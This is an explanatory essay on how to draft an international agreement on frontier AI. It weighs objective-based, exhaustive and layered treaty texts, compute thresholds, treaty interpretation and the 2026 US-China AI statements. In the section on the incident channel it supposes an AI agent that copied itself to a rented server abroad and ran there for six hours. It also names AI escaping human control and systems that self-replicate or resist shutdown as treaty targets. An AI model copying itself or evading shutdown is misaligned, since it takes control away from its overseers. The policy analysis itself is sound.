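# General objectives or exhaustive rules: how to draft an international agreement on frontier AI

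## The drafting choice and the terms it turns on

An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty, or some looser arrangement between states, that limits or oversees how companies and governments build and use the most capable AI systems. No binding agreement of this kind exists as of December 2026, though researchers have published several drafts. Drafters have to decide early how much to spell out. They can write a short text that states the result the parties want and leaves the means to them, or a long one that tries to list every forbidden act, threshold and exception.

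Two versions of the central article show the difference. (Both are illustrations; no state has tabled either.) The first is complete in two sentences:

> No party shall develop an AI system that could escape human control, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Each party shall take whatever measures this requires.

The second opens with a number and goes on for pages:

> No party shall carry out or permit a training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP.

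Definitions of "training run" and "FLOP" follow that sentence, along with a duty to report runs above some lower figure, a procedure for approving them, and a list of permitted activities such as work on self-driving cars. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this limit, with approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

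"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change every year. Developers produce a model through training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data or score well on set tasks. Deployment is the later use of the finished model by people or other programs. An agreement can limit either stage. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on the computing power used for training and expects that states would leave the deployment of systems like today's unrestricted.

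FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that AI chips perform. A training limit in FLOP caps the total number of these operations used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes that total as a key determinant of what a model can do, which is why drafters use it. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about half their peak speed, would perform 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) in a little over three weeks.

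### Length, precision and bindingness

Length, precision and bindingness are separate properties, so the second article is not "harder" law just because it is longer and has a number in it. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) define precision as the degree to which a rule unambiguously fixes the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Bindingness, which they call "obligation", is whether the law obliges states to comply at all.

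Abbott and colleagues argue that precision and bindingness vary independently, and their cases support this. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise but deliberately non-binding, and its signatories specified that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its commitments were mostly worded in general terms or even as exhortations.

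A text's length is also separate from its precision and legal force. A single sentence in the convention on diplomatic relations protects an embassy's archives "at any time and wherever they may be", which leaves the host state very little discretion. Agenda 21, the plan on environment and development that states adopted at Rio in 1992, is long and highly detailed but not legally binding.

So the two-sentence AI article could bind its parties as firmly as the long one. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a written agreement between states under international law counts as a treaty whatever its title. It binds the parties if they meant it to, and lawyers presume that they did unless the parties indicate otherwise. Weak verbs can still leave the parties to a binding text with few firm obligations. The articles of the International Monetary Fund, for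 instance, oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. The US-China summit statements of late 2026 have even less substance. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) described China's one-page September statement as light on details, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how November's understanding would work.

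### Generality and vagueness

Abbott and colleagues contrast a rule, "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", with a standard, "do not drive recklessly". Under the rule, the community decides in advance what is unacceptable, while under the standard it decides afterwards, on the facts of each case, and usually leaves that decision to a court. But wording can be imprecise in two different ways, and the difference matters a lot for a technology that changes every few months.

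The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's stock example is a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. "Vehicle" is a *general* word because it covers many kinds of thing, including cars, lorries, motorcycles and the delivery robots that nobody had in mind when Hart was writing in the 1950s. It is also *vague* because its limits are unclear, so people can argue in good faith about whether it covers roller skates or a child's scooter.

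A park rule can be specific without being very precise, or the reverse. "No motors of any kind" is broad but fairly precise. "No large lorries" is narrower, but people will disagree about what counts as large. "No petrol-driven cars" is both specific and precise, but it doesn't cover electric cars.

The two-sentence AI article is both general and vague. "AI system" is general, and would cover designs that do not exist yet. "Could escape human control" is vague. A developer could reasonably take "could" to mean a real likelihood that testing has shown, while a rival government could reasonably take it to mean any possibility that nobody has ruled out. A drafter who wanted the breadth without most of the vagueness might forbid "any computation that changes the weights of a general-purpose AI model" outside inspected data centres.

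Abbott and colleagues warn that when no outside body has precise authority to interpret a rule, generality tends to invite "deliberate self-interested interpretation". However, most of the treaty phrases they quote as too loose, such as "high labor standards" and "unreasonable" regulation, are vague. Their warning therefore seems to apply more strongly to vagueness than to breadth. A later experiment on how lawyers read treaties varied the two within a single text.

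A precise rule does not always restrain more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Similarly, a compute ceiling above anything that developers plan to train would not constrain those plans.

### Reading a treaty when no court can decide

Inside a country, a judge would settle what "could" means. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if every state in the case consents. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), lists three ways to consent: a standing declaration that accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction towards other states that have done the same, a clause in a treaty, or a special agreement after a dispute arises.

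Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought to 75 the number of states that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The United States withdrew from compulsory jurisdiction in 1985, and China is not on the United Nations' list of declarations. A dispute between the two over an AI agreement would reach the Court only if the agreement included a clause sending disputes there, or if both governments agreed to go there after the dispute began, which seems unlikely.

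That leaves most of the interpretation to the parties' own legal advisers, within some limits. Abbott and colleagues observe that once states have framed a commitment as law, they have to argue from the rule's text, purpose and history, and arguments based purely on interest or power lose their legitimacy. A state that thinks another has broken the rule can also take limited measures of its own, such as withdrawing an equivalent concession.

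The advisers also share a method of interpretation, set out in Article 31 of the Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and any annexes. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. However, the law firm Aceris Law notes that the articles on interpretation count as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the convention.

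Suppose a developer links a hundred small models into a team that could evade control, though none of them could alone. The ordinary meaning of "an AI system" could include or exclude the team, but a preamble about keeping humans in control of AI favours including it. In the numerical article, the agreement's purpose can help interpret the words around the number, such as whether a "training run" includes the computation another model uses to generate the training data. Purpose hardly helps with the number itself, since no good-faith reading turns 10^24 into 10^23.

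Some conduct will fall outside the agreement's text on any fair reading. The default rule for such conduct is the Lotus principle, which in short form is that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Lawyers trace it to a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when the French steamship *Lotus* sank the Turkish *Boz-Kourt* and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, held that Turkey was free to act unless a rule forbade it, because restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

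Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but concedes that the principle now meets near-universal disapproval among international lawyers. Serdy, a former government official, also reckons that states themselves think this way about 98 percent of the time, accepting only the limits they have consented to. Although the figure isn't meant literally, a drafter should write for governments, because they will apply the text.

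The law of the sea has an example of the default at work. States reversed the *Lotus* result by treaty, giving criminal jurisdiction over a collision on the high seas only to the flag state of the accused's ship or the accused's own state. The drafters added a catch-all phrase so that the rule also covered "any other incident of navigation". Italian military guards on a merchant ship off India later shot two fishermen they had mistaken for pirates. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal held that this was not an incident of navigation, since the guards had no part in setting the ship's course or speed. The provision therefore did not apply and, as Serdy reads the award, India had jurisdiction alongside Italy, much as Turkey had in 1926.

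An AI agreement that works by listing specific rules would have many more openings for drafting errors. If an article capped each training run at 10^24 FLOP but omitted post-training (further training of an existing model), a state that already held a large model could keep improving it through a series of runs, each below the cap, and answer every complaint by citing the text. Any party that discovered the gap after signature would have to reopen negotiations with one that benefits from it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals. Four give no figure. The other four cap training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and of these only the one by Scher and colleagues adds a hard cap on post-training.

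A broad prohibition puts the burden on the state that wants to use a new technique. If the technique fits the wording, it is banned from the start, and the state has to ask for an exception. Drafters can still forget an exception and ban harmless research, for instance, but the party that wants to build has every reason to object, whereas a state exploiting a gap in a list benefits from keeping quiet.

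Serdy stresses that under the Lotus principle, the absence of a prohibition does not give a state a positive right or excuse it for breaching another obligation. If a training run that the agreement did not list led to serious damage abroad, the state responsible might still be in breach of other rules.

### Three models

Drafters can choose from three broad models. An *objectives-based* text is a short agreement that states the result to achieve or prevent and leaves the means to the parties or to later decisions. For example, the disarmament article of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons commits the parties to negotiate "in good faith on effective measures" but does not name the measures.

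An *exhaustive* text is meant to list in advance every prohibited act, threshold, procedure and exception. The closest precedents come from arms control. Finke cites the detailed technical requirements and verification rules of START, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships and the diameter of their guns. Several parties violated the naval treaty, some of them "only in spirit", a kind of breach that exact limits make more likely.

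A *layered* text puts a general obligation in the treaty and the detail in annexes, protocols or decisions that are easier to change. Finke's example is the 1985 ozone convention, which largely left what to restrict to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later.

The exhaustive text has the strongest case on enforceability, because an inspector can compare a count of operations with a fixed limit, whereas there is no agreed test for "could escape human control". Finke thinks that limits on what a system can do might capture the danger more accurately than a compute cap, but favours more verifiable limits, partly because no specification of capability levels yet holds up against someone trying to get round it. The objectives-based text is the most flexible, since it needs no amendment to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. It also needs few exceptions,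 because a treaty that forbids only the dangerous result never covers ordinary work on self-driving cars. An exhaustive text has to write that exception out, which gives companies certainty in advance but also creates a boundary that anyone can try to stretch. The layered text can keep a checkable number and change it without reopening the treaty, and its general obligation still applies to anything the list misses. The parties can put exceptions in an annex and narrow them there if somebody abuses them.

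The layered model needs someone to make those later decisions, either the parties meeting together or an *implementing body*, an international organisation that the agreement sets up to monitor, authorise and update. Abbott and colleagues note that when states delegate authority to such a body, imprecise wording widens the body's discretion rather than the states'. The drafters of the European Economic Community's competition rules banned price-fixing by name, added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, and left the European Court to work out what the general ban covered. States do not always want to hand over that much discretion. At the 1998 conference in Rome that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States tried to limit the new court's discretion by asking for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense".

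## Agreeing the aim before the details

Choosing between these models assumes that the governments want roughly the same thing. Sceptics of an AI treaty often start from the details instead. They argue that there is nothing to negotiate until somebody settles which chips an agreement would track, who could use them, how testers would measure a dangerous capability, and whether companies would have to withdraw existing systems.

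David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks who followed the recent pandemic negotiations closely, thinks this is a bad objection. He thinks states with clear and largely shared goals end up with strong treaties, and work out the terms by bargaining. In trade talks, for example, both governments usually want more trade, but each has industries it means to protect. Neither knows the final terms at the start, and they talk largely to find out what the other side will give up. For the same reason, it's too early to say that China or the United States would never agree to a particular limit. A government may accept a term it dislikes in return for something else in the deal.

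Manheim proposes the goal that nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until it is known to be safe. Under this goal, anyone who found a loophole in the rules would have to stop while the parties updated them. Manheim thinks that, besides a goal, experts have to agree that the risk is real and common to everyone, and that states could verify and enforce a limit.

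### Two test cases: pandemics and atomic energy

Manheim's example of a treaty without a shared goal is the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement. Member states decided in 2021 that they needed a binding instrument, but some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger national health systems, more secure supply chains or more attention to disease in animals. The text they adopted in May 2025 includes a little of each and leaves every government in charge of its own health policy. Manheim says it contains no actual commitments. That is slightly too strong, since drug makers that join its sharing scheme are supposed to make about a fifth of their pandemic products available to the WHO. However, members left the scheme's terms to an annex they had yet to negotiate.

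The case fits Manheim's claim. The agreement has a stated aim, to prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics, and no state voted against it, but the aim is so broad that governments with opposed programmes could all sign up to it. But if a weak treaty is the only evidence that its parties never shared a goal, the claim about shared goals can't be proved wrong. A drafter needs evidence earlier, and one way to get it is to put the same hard case to each government and compare the answers.

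The Baruch Plan is more awkward for Manheim's argument. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with mining. No state could veto a violator's punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counterproposal for a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never carried out.

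The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but they disagreed, mostly about who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would still have had the bomb while inspectors toured Soviet laboratories. Under Gromyko's, it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one, which it was. These details decided which country would be vulnerable during the transition, so a shared aim was not enough to produce an agreement. Manheim concludes from the failure that a complete scheme laid down before any bargaining rarely works, but it is weak evidence that writing out a scheme does any harm.

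Manheim's better evidence is what came afterwards: the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a series of limits on American and Soviet, later Russian, arsenals. Everyone wanted to avoid nuclear war, and negotiators dealt with one part of the problem at a time. This record does support starting without a full scheme, with some reservations:

- It took 22 years to get from Baruch to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more countries tested a bomb in that time. Manheim concedes that the world was lucky nuclear weapons developed slowly, and thinks it is already late to begin on AI.
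- The goal was less widely shared than Manheim suggests. Manheim describes nuclear powers as having generally embraced a policy of no first use, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France all keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.
- A technical dispute set the scope of the 1963 treaty. It leaves out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections.

### What a worked text adds

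One of Manheim's own conditions is that states can verify a limit, which can't be judged until someone says what the limit applies to, who does the counting and which buildings they can enter. This is probably the best reason to write a draft early, as Scher and colleagues did for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Manheim expects that such drafts will go nowhere and won't dictate what a real treaty contains. That seems right, but a draft can still be useful. An official who has heard that limits on training are unworkable can read how one would work, and then object to a particular step.

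Drafts also reveal disagreement quickly. In 1946 the Americans and the Soviets found within five days that they disagreed about who would disarm first. Negotiators of the pandemic agreement spent more than three years on a text that still left its most contested scheme to an annex.

A draft also gives supporters a text to defend. In October 1996 Canada invited every state that wanted a ban on anti-personnel landmines to come back and sign one by the end of 1997. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. When the United States later asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, the other governments had a clear text to defend, and they refused. They adopted the convention in September 1997. The landmine ban had both a shared aim and an early draft, so it doesn't show which mattered more. It also went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. An agreement on frontier AI would need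 the United States and China, because the leading developers are American and Chinese.

But opponents can attack the worst clause in a full draft, and people who agree on the aim may split over the wording. Manheim also worries about locking in details too soon. A drafter can reduce these risks by asking governments to agree on one sentence of purpose and circulating the full text alongside it as one way to achieve that purpose.

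### The call for red lines

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines chose not to specify in the call what should be prohibited. They launched it in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced prohibitions against AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow in any circumstances.

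The organisers did not name specific lines, partly because they thought the exact wording was delicate and should come out of a dedicated negotiation. They also expected that naming even one would probably make the project fail. The core team itself could not settle on wording for the various lines, and one organiser thought some versions would have done more harm than good.

They did give examples in an accompanying Q&A, including bans on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down immediately if humans lose control of them. Critics replied that almost none of the examples had a clear trigger, and that AI had arguably already crossed one, the line against helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. They also predicted trouble later, because people had signed the same text while imagining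 very different rules.

The organisers answered that a somewhat arbitrary threshold can still work. They argued that a regulator in aviation or nuclear power can set a maximum chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and that having a limit matters more than whether it should be ten times higher or lower. They would leave a technical body to turn each line into a test and revise it as the science changes.

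Both sides have a point, because a public call and a treaty do different jobs. The organisers wanted attention and got around 300 mentions in the press. Nobody has to comply with a call, so its vagueness does little harm at first. Governments that signed an equally vague treaty would learn what they had agreed to only when one of them accused another of breaking it. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and there is still no agreement.

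### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI at least three times. Fudan University traces the idea to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, which led to one round of talks in Geneva the following May. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They agreed again during President Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

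That visit added a channel for incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days earlier and had excluded chip export controls from the proposal. Each government then published its own account of the result. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese account is a list of eight points from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

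| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
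| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight points |

The sentences are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together and then each side put in its own term. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had adopted Trump's term, and said that it "respects the US side's wording".

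Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems well beyond human ability, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A treaty clause that forbade the parties to build "super intelligence" would ban no existing system under the first meaning, but the whole AI industry under the second. The Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a term a special meaning only if the parties intended it, and Beijing has carefully avoided saying that it intended one.

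Neither account defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American text also gives no starting date for the channel and does not specify what information each side would share. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) adds that the text names no agency to run the channel and no procedure for using it. Bessent came closest to defining an incident before the summit, when he mentioned AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

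Those examples leave plenty of room for argument. Suppose a Chinese company finds that one of its agents copied itself to a rented server in Singapore, ran there for six hours and was then deleted. The company might regard this as a bug it had fixed, while the United States might think it was exactly the kind of incident the channel is for.

Some of these gaps are worse than others. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was for use "in time of emergency", and the agreement did not define an emergency. It did specify the equipment and the cities through which the telegraph cable would run, and the line was working within about ten weeks. A channel that either side may use can have a vague trigger, as long as someone is at the other end, but a duty to report needs a more precise one. When the same two governments promised in 1971 to tell each other about nuclear accidents, they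 defined the trigger as an unexplained incident that might detonate a weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war.

The AI channel has neither the working equipment of 1963 nor the defined trigger of 1971. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel as a way to report "serious" incidents. Neither September text uses that word. Bessent also said that the two countries expected to compare methods of testing models before release. Less than a week after the speech, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was still not operational and that communication so far had depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

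### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI, which Bessent announced in a television interview the next day, was that humans must stay involved when militaries use it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks. On the same day, however, the two leaders and President Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

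Without a text, the understanding is whatever Bessent said it was, and Bessent put it in three ways in one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes all three:

1. Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

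A drone that picks out a single truck and destroys it with no operator watching breaks the rule as first stated. It probably complies with the second and third versions, since destroying one truck is hardly a major action. If a general approves an invasion and software then chooses every target, the third version allows this because a human was involved in the launch, but the first forbids it. None of the three versions defines how much a person has to do to count as "involved", so an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute might qualify.

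Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a war. By working through such scenarios, negotiators could find out with little effort which of Bessent's three rules they meant.

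### Whether the two governments share an aim

The two governments' language is closest on human control. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent's November speech spoke similarly of keeping human judgment in command.

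Trump has been much less consistent. Before the September summit he wrote of super intelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China held the same position, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. After the talks he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the day of the meeting in which Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. On 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found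 no further detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

No single remark should be given too much weight, but together they suggest that the governments share a worry about accidents and misunderstandings and have not agreed that anyone should build less. The shared worry is enough for a hotline, but a limit on training would also need that agreement. Trump's complaint that China wants to stop American progress is close to the problem of 1946, which was that any limit affects the country in the lead differently from the one behind. In Manheim's terms, the two states that matter most do not yet have a shared goal for a treaty on superintelligence, and more detailed drafting would not create one. But a draft might show each government what the other would have to give up, which they have avoided spelling out in their summit statements.

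### The San Francisco Declaration

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a text on AI that does have an agreed aim. The partners were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is meant to protect the supply chains AI depends on. It calls for a joint response when another country uses trade as a weapon, supplies are interrupted or governments distort markets. It focuses on sensitive technology, where the signatories say they will work together against theft and smuggling, and on critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks.

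These are general aims, much like those in the US-China statements, but the ten governments agreed on them more easily because all of them already belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The aims also concern who can obtain the technology rather than how capable it may become. Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

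The declaration makes the absence of chip export controls from the US-China talks more conspicuous. Bessent kept them out of the September proposal, and on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Washington is deciding, with its partners and through its own regulations, who gets AI chips. A cap on training measured in FLOP would require the United States and China to account to each other for their chips, so they would have to bring that subject back into their talks.

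## How much to settle before signature

Even if the United States and China came to share an aim, their negotiators would still have to choose which questions to answer in the text and which to leave until a real case comes up. Drafters of domestic laws face the same choice, and economists have worked out a good part of the answer.

### Counting the cases

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, which settle a question in advance, as a speed limit does, with standards, which leave it until afterwards, as a ban on reckless driving does. Rules typically take more effort to create, because the drafters have to do the research and the arguing first. Standards tend to take more effort to use, because a company has to work out what "safe" requires before it acts, and the adjudicator has to work it out again later.

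A rule is therefore worth the trouble if enough cases come up. The break-even number of cases is:

n* = (drafting cost of rule − drafting cost of standard) / (cost per case under standard − cost per case under rule)

In an invented example, a rule costs 100 to draft and a standard costs 20, while each case costs 1 under the rule and 5 under the standard. Their total costs are equal at n* = (100 − 20) / (5 − 1) = 20 cases. If the technology changes and the parties have to redraft the rule twice, at 50 each time, its drafting cost rises to 200 and n* rises to 45.

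| Total cost (invented figures) | 10 cases | 20 cases | 45 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 120 | 245 |
| Rule, never redrafted | 110 | 120 | 145 |
| Rule, redrafted twice | 210 | 220 | 245 |

Between states, 50 may be far too low a figure for a redraft. If every party can block an amendment, any of them can hold out for a concession. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, calls this problem hold-up and suggests that non-binding agreements can sometimes avoid it, since a state faces a lower penalty for departing from the old rule and can try out a better one on its own. For AI, that flexibility does not seem worth the weaker penalty, because the state most eager to depart from a limit on training would usually be the one that wants to train more.

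Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out how it applies to something they are planning. An engineer can estimate the FLOP in a planned training run in a few minutes. Working out whether the finished model "could escape human control" might take months of testing, most of which can't start until the model exists.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is settled from how detailed it is. This distinction helps with the common complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless large runs and miss dangerous small ones. That complaint is mostly about the rule being too simple. Drafters could answer some of it with a more complicated rule, such as one with a lower limit for models trained on virus genomes, without moving to a standard.

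### Few cases and very large mistakes

An AI agreement might produce few cases. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any given time. If five developers each started four very large training runs a year (also invented numbers), they would reach 20 cases in a year and 45 in a bit over two years. The parties could easily need two redrafts in that time. So the choice is close if we count only the work of drafting and checking.

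But the harm from wrong decisions probably matters more than those costs. The formula leaves it out, and here a wrong decision could be catastrophic. Including it only requires adding the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the resulting loss, to the cost of each case.

We can keep the original figures and set the loss from a mistake at 1,000. If decisions go wrong 2 percent of the time under the standard and 1 percent under the rule, each case costs 25 under the standard and 11 under the rule, and the rule is cheaper overall from the sixth case onwards. If the error rates are reversed, each case costs 15 under the standard and 21 under the rule, so the rule always costs more. If the loss from a mistake is a million, drafting costs hardly matter, and the choice depends almost entirely on which kind of text leads to fewer disastrous mistakes.

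Nobody has measured those error rates for AI. A rule fails when someone finds a dangerous method that it doesn't cover. The error rate of a standard depends heavily on who applies it, because they may be biased, too optimistic or badly informed.

A standard for frontier training would also need somebody to apply it before a run starts, as a licensing authority does. Courts can enforce a ban on reckless driving reasonably well after the event, because most reckless drivers do limited damage and the fines deter others. But if a company loses control of a very capable model, a later judgment may be of no use to anyone. Scher and colleagues' draft already requires approval for a middle band of training runs, and an approving body could judge them against a broad standard.

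### Who decides the doubtful case

Abbott and colleagues place international agreements on three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation is how far states give third parties the authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. It is weakest when the parties bargain between themselves, stronger with mediation and non-binding arbitration, and strongest with courts whose decisions are binding.

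All the agreements in this table are binding, and they differ on the other two dimensions.

| | Precise text | Imprecise text |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong delegation** | The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | The European Economic Community's original competition rules |
| **Weak delegation** | US-Soviet arms control treaties; the Montreal Protocol | The 1985 ozone convention |

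Abbott and colleagues rank such combinations by giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. They regard imprecise rules with a strong decision-maker as a common and effective response to uncertainty. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase that on its own could mean almost anything. American courts and agencies have spent more than a century working out what the phrase covers, so a company's lawyers can now look up most of the answers.

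Suppose that in the invented example, the first ten cases under the standard cost 5 each, but later ones cost only 2 because this sort of precedent has settled most of the questions. The rule would then break even at 50 cases instead of 20.

A vague treaty gets none of this benefit if there is no trusted body to interpret it. The parties interpret it for themselves, and as Abbott and colleagues point out, no central legislature exists to overrule a self-serving reading. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that American officials think could escape human control, and the Chinese government says it could not. The US government can object, but its reading of the treaty has no more authority than China's. When the same dispute arises over an American model six months later, neither side has a ruling to cite, and each has learned that the other reads the clause in its own favour. A court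 would have settled the first dispute with a ruling that was binding on both governments and available for every developer to read.

Vagueness can also cast doubt on whether a clause is legally binding. Abbott and colleagues cite the US State Department's manual, under which very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be legally bound. The two-sentence article could still be binding, but a government that wanted to escape it could argue that it was not.

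How much governments want to write down also depends on who will make the later decisions. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision, a sign of high legalisation, can also be a sign of low delegation. A government that distrusts the implementing body will push for a longer treaty, even if it accepts that the details will become outdated.

### Gaps and bargaining power

Even a very long treaty will have gaps. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) observes that real contracts are badly worded, ambiguous and missing important things. The critical question is then who has the right to decide about whatever is missing. Hart calls this the residual control right, and treats owning an asset as holding that right over it.

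Hart's example is a power plant that is considering a site next to a coal mine. The two can sign a contract for the quantity, quality and price of coal for years ahead, but nobody can list all the impurities coal might contain. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can now charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal, because the plant has no other practical supplier. If the plant's owners foresee this, they may build halfway between several mines instead, and pay more for transport every year.

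Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose one country gives up its largest data centres in return for a cap on training runs, and its rival's companies then find a way to improve models that the cap doesn't cover. Under the *Lotus* default, the rival decides what to do with the new method. It can demand large concessions in return for restraint, and the first country can't rebuild its data centres quickly. A government that expects this may keep a research programme in reserve or refuse to close anything, so a gap can weaken an agreement years before anyone exploits it.

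The power plant can protect itself by buying the mine, but states can't buy each other's AI industries. The nearest equivalent is to give the residual right to a joint body. In Hart's model, though, the mine's manager has less reason to come up with ideas after the purchase, because the plant's owner can veto them or take much of the gain. A developer that needed international permission for every new safety technique might similarly invest less in finding new ones.

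Hart's model is too optimistic about renegotiation for an agreement on frontier AI. It assumes that both sides can see what the contract left out and will bargain efficiently, so the gaps harm only the investments they made beforehand. But a company might know about a new training method for a year before a foreign government hears of it, and governments often fail to reach deals that would benefit both.

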